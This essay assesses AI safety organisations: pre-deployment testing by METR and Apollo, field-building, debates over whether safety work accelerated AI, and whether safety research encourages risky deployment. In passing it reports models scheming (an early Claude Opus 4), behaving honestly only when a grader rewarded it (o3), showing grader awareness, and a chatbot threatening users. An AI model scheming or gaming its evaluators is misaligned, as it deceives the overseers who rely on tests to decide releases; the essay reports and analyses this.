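METR tests companies' models, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12, and METR did the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts access to the models and free use of them. Other groups have different specialities; SecureBio, for example, tests whether a model contains knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

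Testers usually have very little time. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
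| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | Ten working days |

When evaluators have so little time, they have to rely heavily on what the company tells them. When METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own.

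The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. Three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the researchers kept all their conclusions. For the November assessment of its research speed, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

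Several companies give early access voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He blamed this for the short testing periods and the limits on how much testers can use a model. It could also make evaluators too gentle, though METR has been willing to criticise. METR (2026) wrote in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

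There is no clear public case of a non-profit evaluator delaying a release. Apollo perhaps came closest in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that the model often schemed, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic released a later version and disclosed Apollo's findings and advice in its own report on the model. Its staff had already noticed a related problem in the early version, so they might have held that version back anyway.

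Companies have delayed models for other reasons. OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 because the US government wanted early access, the news site teiss reported. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests by its own safety staff, according to Reuters. Even government testers can run out of time. OpenAI said GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every serious method its testers had verified for getting help with hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute had been unable to check the final version.

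Some reviews come too late to affect a release. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, the public had been using the model for weeks. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but admitted it would have been less confident without those weeks of use. An outside check is supposed to give people a reason to trust a model before its release, but this one relied partly on evidence from after the release.

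Evaluators may have had more influence on what companies report and how much access they give. Anthropic revised its report on Opus 4.6 between METR's first and second reviews, and later announced that it would let independent evaluators see more. Either change could be a response to METR, but neither Anthropic nor METR has said so in those reviews.

### People

Organisations that train or recruit people may have had a bigger effect than research organisations. In Coefficient's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences.

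Coefficient has an interest in the result, since it gave more than $150 million to this sort of work in 2025. Its grant-maker acknowledges that some of the survey's respondents came through the programmes themselves, that respondents knew who was asking, and that their answers mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. The survey also covered only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it can't show how many went to the same student groups and then took up something else.

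About 150 of the roughly 400 alumni of ML4Good, a training programme, now work in AI safety, according to its founder, some of them at the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. More than a third is impressive, but people who sign up for such a course are already interested, and some would have entered the field without it.

The March 2026 post also tells the stories of nine people, whom its author admits partly cherry-picking. Two work at AI companies (Google DeepMind and OpenAI), two at Coefficient, and two at the research groups Apollo and Redwood. The other three mostly train people, run events or explain AI to the public. Several credit chance meetings. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat.

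An organisation can help someone even if the work they do there isn't useful. Nanda describes his internship at the Future of Humanity Institute as "kind of useless impact wise", but it was one of three he did in a year, and that year convinced him that AI safety was a realistic career.

One commenter on the post doubted that recruiting would remain worthwhile, guessing that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI's own ability to do research. The post's author replied to a similar worry that many newcomers do useful work in less than a year. The author also conceded that recruiters can do harm, for example by misrepresenting the ideas or giving influence to the wrong people, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried.

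### What would have happened anyway

If Apollo had not existed, OpenAI could have run the July 2026 study itself, since it owned the versions of o3. Anthropic was already looking at something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. University researchers could have developed the method on gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, but they could not have tried it on o3 without OpenAI's help. Somebody would probably have found the problem eventually, but Apollo found it sooner and measured it well.

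The same goes for part of METR's work. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR published its estimate. A company has much less reason to announce that its risk report is badly argued or that it may have crossed its own warning threshold. Outsiders' criticism is therefore the hardest thing to replace, although there is little sign so far that it has changed what companies release.

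Governments could do more of the testing, but they depend partly on the non-profits. They hire people whom the non-profits trained, and at least one government unit uses testing software that METR wrote. Closing the non-profits would therefore weaken government testing too, though nobody has estimated by how much.

It is even harder to say who caused the field to grow. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the growth to the rise of large language models, but argues that the field would be much smaller without deliberate recruiting. Its main evidence is the Coefficient survey, in which 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer. The claim is plausible, but respondents might have joined the field even without the influences they credited.

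In interviews, Hobbhahn says that Apollo definitely would not exist without MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient guesses that having friends in Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. If she works in the field for ten years, those six months are 5% of her career, but the usual argument for recruiting credits the recruiter with all ten years. Hobbhahn also credits his grants, his mentor and the donors who paid for Apollo's start. If each supporter claims Apollo as its own achievement, Apollo gets counted several times.

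Nobody can directly measure how much risk an organisation has averted. In the earlier worked example, an organisation lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, which would change the outcome in only one case in 5,000. People can check whether a finding was new and whether a company acted on it, but to know how much the action lowered the risk, they would need to know how likely the catastrophe was beforehand.

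A donor might settle for a substitute measure, such as whether new models do better on tests of honesty. But in the July study, the late version of o3 looked fairly trustworthy only when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty, which is a good reason to be careful with that measure.

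## Whether safety organisations have sped up AI development

When safety organisations warned that AI could become extremely powerful, some of the people they convinced began building it. Critics within the field say that these warnings helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that safety researchers also developed the training method that made chatbots worth selling. To show that a safety organisation sped up AI development, a critic has to show both that it contributed to one of these events and that powerful AI will arrive sooner as a result. The contributions are fairly well documented, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much they shortened the time to powerful AI.

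### DeepMind and Peter Thiel

In August 2010, about a month after the LessWrong dispute, the Singularity Institute held its yearly Singularity Summit in San Francisco. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came looking for money to start DeepMind, a London company that would try to build general AI. According to *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, also places Hassabis's meeting with Thiel at the conference.

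Hassabis had spent a year preparing for that meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reported, citing the *New York Times*. This was the first significant investment in DeepMind, and more than four times what the Singularity Institute spent in a year.

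There is good evidence for the introduction but only weak evidence that DeepMind needed it. Hassabis had picked out Thiel long before the summit and would probably have looked for another way to reach him. But few other investors would have funded general AI in 2010. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history explains that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so unfashionable, and that he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Without Thiel, the founders might have had to wait a year or two for a less adventurous investor, or longer if his money had made the idea respectable.

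Thiel's fund seems to have ended up with over a quarter of the company. Pulse Nigeria put the fund's share of Google's reported $600 million purchase price at about $164 million. Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's donors, has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1%.

### OpenAI

Safety concerns had a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Ben Hoffman, a blogger who knew many people in the field, wrote in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017) that Musk had heard the arguments of people like Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom and accepted that there was something to worry about. In Hoffman's account, Musk at first hoped that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge, but Hassabis told him that AI would follow people there.

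Altman emailed Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In 2010, Roko had used the same premise, that other people would build AI regardless, to argue that the institutes deserved money. Altman and Musk concluded from this premise that they should build AI themselves.

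Hoffman thought this was a disaster. If the two companies' research was leading towards superintelligence, he argued, then OpenAI made a race more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, but a company with a close rival is tempted to skip steps. OpenAI also planned to publish its results, which would help less careful groups catch up. If the research was not leading towards superintelligence, OpenAI still drew money, attention and talent away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the long-term problem.

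Hoffman guessed that the research was probably not leading there, which looks wrong now. His warning about a race has held up well, but his fear about openness has not, since OpenAI published less and less and released almost no technical details about GPT-4 in 2023. He also assumed that DeepMind would have used its lead to be careful, but Google owned DeepMind by then and might not have let it wait.

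In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky, by then one of the best-known critics of companies like Altman's, had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this, so he was not expressing regret. Altman is a good witness to the decision to start OpenAI because he helped make it, but he is a much weaker witness on how long everybody else would have taken without Yudkowsky.

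### The 2017 grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Hoffman called it the funder's largest grant ever, bigger than its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2012 that donors should withhold money from a safety organisation, joined the board of OpenAI, which was building AI.

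Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, in which Karnofsky would help oversee safety and governance, rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The $30 million was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI says it received as a charity. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so any effect of the grant on OpenAI's pace was probably limited to its first few years. If Open Philanthropy had not made the grant, one of the founders could have given the money instead.

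It is less clear that Open Philanthropy gained the influence it hoped for. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Board members may still have improved OpenAI's safety work in less visible ways.

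### How RLHF works

The accusation about chatbots concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four main steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text. The model can then write fluently, but it often ignores what the user asked for.
2. People look at pairs of the model's answers to the same request and choose the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
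4. Developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The usual formula for the third step is:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point more than B, A's chance rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's real choices as closely as possible.

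Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge for themselves. He had considered testing the idea with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start. Geoffrey Irving, who now runs the safety group Resolution, led the team that applied the method to language models. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

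### Whether RLHF brought powerful AI closer

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends this work. Christiano argued that safety research usually accounts for a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to make AI more capable. He thought companies could have got much the same result by training models to imitate good examples, and that someone would have been increasingly certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters will hate taxes more.

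He made a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation now behind LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He argued that if RLHF was such an obvious next step, other companies should have set it up in the meantime, but only Anthropic had, and its founders came from OpenAI.

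Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained on highly rated answers. He believed that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka pointed out that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would help sell AI.

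Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, guessed that half of it could vary from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to which products succeeded. This left $50 billion to $125 billion, so for his estimate to hold, ChatGPT only had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount. Christiano had found the $10 billion unreasonable, but once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment in AI, he was probably happy to accept a 2% to 5% increase in the total.

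Their estimates of the time lost were closer than the argument suggests:

| Event | Who made the estimate | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher because he expected the new money to go more directly towards general AI than most investment does, and because he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his numbers it brought powerful AI forward by at least one to two months. That is significant, but much less than "made chatbots sellable" might suggest. He also worried that Microsoft and Google had started racing each other and would be harder to regulate, which an estimate in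 weeks doesn't capture.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened its users. Habryka, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, took this as evidence that companies could not sell a chatbot without it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that also lacked RLHF. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the case can't settle their disagreement.

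Habryka's best point was that people had defended RLHF research to him with two inconsistent claims: that it was valuable because it might not happen without them, and that it did no harm because somebody else would do it. Christiano had never believed the first claim. He thought developing the method early was useful because safety researchers could then start on what came next. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models of GPT-3's generation, and that his estimate of the model size it needed had been wrong by a factor of about 100. The early start was therefore worth less to safety than he had hoped, since researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

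He thought a better case against safety researchers was that some of them had helped to train the language models in the first place. This charge is more serious than the one about RLHF, and Christiano's arguments about RLHF don't rebut it.

### What a year's speed-up costs

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), staff at Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, objected to Christiano's reasoning. They argued that early progress compounds, so a small push now could bring disaster much sooner. They also argued that if every safety researcher dismissed their own contribution as small, the total could still be large. For example, if 100 people each sped up AI by four days, it would arrive more than a year sooner. However, if Christiano's guess about his own ranking is right, few safety researchers can have contributed as much as he did.

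In the comments, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out a mistake in the argument about compounding. Suppose AI doubles in capability every year and a discovery makes it 1% better today. Everyone else would have needed about five days to make the same progress, so the discovery brings each later milestone forward by about five days, whether it is two years away or twenty, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. Another commenter noted that a different growth curve might give a different answer, but the critics had not proposed one.

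Christiano argued in the same discussion that speeding up AI now would bring the most dangerous systems forward by a smaller amount. He found it plausible that if AI looks a year more advanced today, those systems would arrive only half a year sooner. Progress also depends on building chips, training engineers, raising money and developing products, and an impressive model can't speed up all of these by a full year. People would therefore lose a year of the early period, when AI is weak, but gain half a year of the later period, when it is strong enough for researchers to study the dangers.

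The net value of a one-year speed-up, measured in early years, is:

net value = (1 − k) × w − 1

Here k is the part of the year that carries through to the end, and w is how much a later year is worth compared with an early one. With Christiano's k of 0.5, the speed-up breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much. The result depends heavily on k:

| Part of the year that carries through (k) | How much a later year must be worth to break even (w) |
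|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 early years |
| 0.5 | 2 early years |
| 0.75 | 4 early years |
| 1 | No value is high enough |

Christiano believed that later years were worth a lot more, because safety research is easier and better funded when the danger is close. The growth in the field's funding since 2017 fits this. The value of k is more doubtful. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, replied that its preliminary data showed no sign of progress slowing after a large advance. If progress doesn't slow, k is close to 1 and nearly the whole year is lost. The data were limited and the group had done no rigorous statistics, but Christiano had no data for his figure.

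He thought speeding up AI had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, while his critics put the change at GPT-2, about a year earlier. Both sides therefore agreed that making AI more capable in 2023 was probably harmful, and disagreed mainly about how harmful it was.

### The Lightcone Offices

The safety organisation Lightcone closed a shared workspace partly because the managers feared that it was doing harm. Lightcone had opened it in Berkeley, California, in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told users in January 2023 that the workspace would close, and its last day was 24 March. They later published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023).

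Between 500 and 600 people had used Lightcone's offices, including guests and partygoers. The organisations AI Impacts, FAR and Encultured had their main offices there. Each month Lightcone spent $70,000 on rent, about $35,000 on food and drink, and about $5,000 on contractors. With staff time, that comes to about $1.4 million a year. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a flexible rented space to find out whether anyone wanted an office.

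Habryka had assumed that the people he was helping were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If they were, it made sense to help them all do more. He had doubted this for some time, and his doubts grew much stronger when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. He thought the dishonesty and ruthless planning behind FTX were close to normal in the wider movement.

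Much of his list concerned speeding up AI. He believed that:

- people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had done a large share of the research that made AI more capable
- talking about the danger had mostly made people excited about general AI and keen to build it first
- much safety research was hard to tell apart from research on capabilities, partly because researchers gained support by presenting it as both.

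Pace also had more practical complaints, including that running two sites was distracting and that an office gave the team little room to experiment. He had hoped users would push each other to do great work, but few did. He also thought the movement was attracting people who wanted an interesting, well-paid job, and that Lightcone had been admitting people for their good standing in the movement, even when he saw no sign that they had done great work.

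One reader asked what most of this had to do with an office. People there seemed to the reader to strongly disapprove of speeding up AI, and the reader found it hard to see how desks and lunches would lead to another AI company. Another pointed out that Lightcone could choose whom to admit. Pace answered that a clever, charismatic person with terrible ethics might gain a good reputation in the movement, use the office to recruit talented people and then do something corrupt with them. He thought Bankman-Fried would have got a place if the offices had existed five years earlier and he had asked for one. A third reader, a trainee researcher, said being there had more than tripled how fast they learned.

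These objections are fairly strong. Habryka and Pace gave reasons to distrust the movement as a whole, but little evidence that the office itself had made anything worse. Habryka admitted he was very unsure, and that some of his gloom might come from feeling out of place as his surroundings became more professional. Pace became more hopeful after interviewing 16 people who used the office, because he learned of benefits he had not known about.

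Nobody could say how much the movement had sped up AI, either. One commenter guessed about five years, while Habryka gave only a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. Five years is far more than the few weeks at stake in the argument over ChatGPT, because that guess includes the effect of founding whole companies.

According to one reader, the organisations that had used the offices raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders that had supported Lightcone. If that is right, the closure did little to slow the movement down. It did free Lightcone's staff to turn a run-down Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and charges for them. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, whereas more than 100 people had near-permanent access to the offices. Lightcone's staff say that charging makes people less inclined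 to flatter them, and that they feel better about the people they now support.

### Anthropic's case for building AI

Habryka was particularly worried about Anthropic. Its link to the safety movement is clearer than DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more weight on safety. Much of its early money also came from people concerned about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round, Dustin Moskovitz invested, and FTX put in about $500 million in 2022.

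Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. It also says that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need access to those models. It adds that a leading company can set standards for its rivals and has more influence with governments. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka replied that the plan was not doomed but depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust the company was just another competitor. He said he could judge their character only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders.

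Some evidence supports Anthropic's side. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it. After it published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. But METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up is evidence against it. A company that is catching up can say that its rivals set the pace, but that defence is much less convincing for Anthropic now that it is one of the leaders.

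On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February, its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

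METR's estimate somewhat supports the accusation about racing. The number of signatures adds less support, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also doesn't show that AI would be advancing more slowly without Anthropic, since Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and done the same work there.

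### Whether to count the AI companies

In March 2026, commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a Coefficient Giving grant-maker's post about recruiting and training people, argued over how to count all this. One wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of such work. If they count, the commenter said, the work's record so far is probably "strongly net negative", though it wasn't clear that they should.

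Habryka found that plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The movement had spent years publicly warning about the problem for altruistic reasons, and had become one of the few groups people turned to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. His judgement was noticeably kinder than the one he gave in 2023.

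The grant-maker agreed, but doubted that the acceleration had been large and argued that without the movement, the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare usefully. Habryka's rule is fair, but it doesn't settle the question, because the benefits are as hard to measure as the harms. The rule also counts against defenders of the movement who take credit for awareness of AI risk but attribute the AI companies entirely to others.

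The grant-maker also argues that so much money and talent now goes into AI for ordinary commercial reasons that a safety organisation can speed it up very little. This point matters more for a donor in 2026, because defunding the movement today would not close the AI companies, even if the movement did great harm by helping to start them.

The remaining worry is that training programmes supply the companies with staff. One commenter tried to answer it with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But 5% more people are then working on capabilities, so the programme could still do harm if time matters more than the ratio. In practice the split is far better than this even one. Another commenter said that eight alumni of the MATS programme work in safety for every one in capabilities.

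Habryka doubted that job titles were the right test. He asked whether a programme mostly puts people where they will be rewarded for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. A safety job at an AI company could fail that test, because the employer makes money by selling more capable models.

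## Whether safety work makes dangerous systems more likely to be deployed

Safety research can make each AI system safer and still increase the risk of catastrophe. Companies hesitate to release a system that fails often and in public. If researchers fix those failures, a company can release a stronger system sooner, and customers will trust that system with more. But the same research may do nothing to prevent rarer and larger failures, which would then happen sooner, when people are less wary.

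Critics of RLHF complained that safety researchers had helped make AI useful enough to sell. The argument that safety work makes deployment more likely applies even to research that adds nothing to what AI can do, because the research only has to remove a reason for holding a system back. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes, describes something similar. In his stories, developers test their systems and need some level of "safety" before they can sell them, but the world prepares very little for AI with dangerous goals of its own.

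### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) give the argument its most general form in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. She would break a few bones if she fell now but would die if she fell from much higher, so the bystander should refuse.

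They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

- **Certain failure.** AI will have a safety failure at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- **Comparison.** With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
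- **Common decency.** Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, nobody should provide the safety measures. For example, if the damage from a failure doubles every year, a safety measure that delays the first failure from year 5 to year 10 makes that failure 32 times as bad.

The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because these precautions don't help anyone develop a more dangerous threat. It also weakens if damage has an upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that the argument would then hold only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal, though they doubt that AI has such a limit, since it could torture people as well as kill them. But for a donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction, the damage reaches its limit once AI can kill everyone. After that, a later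 failure is no worse than an earlier one, and delay gives people more years to live and to look for a solution, so the argument applies only to the period before AI becomes that powerful.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to reject a premise. Cappelen and his co-authors consider three responses.

Optimists don't think failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure within a century is 63%. If the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is below 2%. But if the damage a failure would cause also doubles every year, the expected damage per year stays the same, so the annual chance has to fall by more than half each year for expected damage to fall.

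The philosophers see three obstacles to that:

- **Bottlenecks.** Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, so there is a limit to how reliable it can be.
- **The perfection barrier.** Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, and damage doesn't. A bullseye that covers 10% of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard to hit as the board.
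- **Fluctuation.** AI might help people to make AI safe, but even if the two abilities grow together, danger will sometimes get ahead, and a brief lead could be enough.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can keep ever stronger systems safe forever, but they don't show that failure is certain, because people could stop building stronger systems. A reader on LessWrong objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, which is to pause. A pause is like persuading the climber to come down, so the comparison premise is false for a pause. The philosophers mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. A donor whom they convince therefore has a reason to stop funding some technical research, but not groups that campaign for a halt.

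Another reader thought the paper assumed its conclusion. This is a little unfair, since any valid argument can look that way once someone lists the premises, but the paper's argument does depend mostly on the comparison premise. A third reader worried that the argument applied to their own alignment methods, then pointed out that companies seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. If companies would move just as fast without safety work, withholding it would achieve nothing.

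Mitigation means limiting the damage when AI does fail. It depends on the same fallible people as prevention, and harm is often harder to undo than to cause. Some harm, such as death, cannot be undone at all. Mitigation may also make the date of the first failure less predictable, which can raise the expected damage. If the damage a failure would cause doubles every year, a failure certain to happen in year 5 causes 32 units of damage. A failure equally likely in year 3 or year 7 causes 68 on average, although the average date is the same.

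However, the philosophers concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea. The climber will get higher, but she can also grab the handles as she falls. Much real safety work resembles the handles. A system that shuts down a misbehaving model may encourage a company to train stronger models, but it also limits what any of them can do.

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but say the total outcome matters more. Cappelen and colleagues class this as a challenge to the comparison premise. It looks more like a challenge to the getting-worse premise, since holists agree that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.

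Their best example concerns a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be on the town. The philosophers reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. Destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself, and saving people from small AI accidents might attract investment that makes a larger one happen sooner.

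Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure. The reply is that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This reply is weak, because a climber who has broken an ankle may decide to give up climbing. The philosophers call the hope of learning from failure somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. Others hope that AI will do enough good before a catastrophe to outweigh it. The reply to them is that AI's distant benefits are as speculative as its distant harms.

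### The risk a developer accepts

Nathan Barnard raised a similar worry on the Effective Altruism Forum, based on developers' incentives. A company can't make money from a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and its managers don't want to die in a catastrophe, so they release a system only if they think the risk is below some level. But human extinction would also harm everyone else, so they will accept more risk than is best for society.

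Suppose a developer will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is 5% or less, while society, counting everyone's losses, should accept no more than 0.1%. The table uses invented figures and assumes that nobody else releases a similar system.

| Risk before research | Risk after research | What the developer does | Risk that society faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | Releases it either way | Falls from 4% to 2% |
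| 8% | 4% | Releases it only after the research | Rises from zero to 4% |
| 20% | 10% | Holds it back either way | Stays at zero |
| 8% | 0.05% | Releases it only after the research | Rises from zero to 0.05%, an acceptable level |

Research does harm in the second row because it makes the system safe enough for the developer but not for everybody else. It helps in the top row, where the developer was going to release the system anyway. In the bottom row, it makes the system safe enough that the benefits of release outweigh the risk.

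The second row looks different if a less careful rival might release an equally dangerous system. Let g be the chance that this happens when the first developer holds back. If only one of the two systems comes out, the research lowers the total risk when:

risk after research < g × risk before research

If safety research cuts the chance that a deployed system causes a catastrophe from 8% to 4%, but also makes deployment certain, it reduces the overall risk only if the system had more than a 50% chance of being deployed anyway. Several companies now compete to build the strongest models, so that chance may well be higher than 50%. A donor who thinks nobody can stop the race should therefore worry less about safety research encouraging deployment than one who thinks a single careful company could hold AI back.

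The developer may also misjudge the risk. If research removes only the obvious faults, a system's risk might appear to fall from 8% to 4% when it is still 8%, and the developer releases it. Barnard thought this most likely if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, because a company would be selling profitable, well-behaved products until then and would expect the next one to behave well too. If the danger grows gradually, more safety research reduces the harm at each stage.

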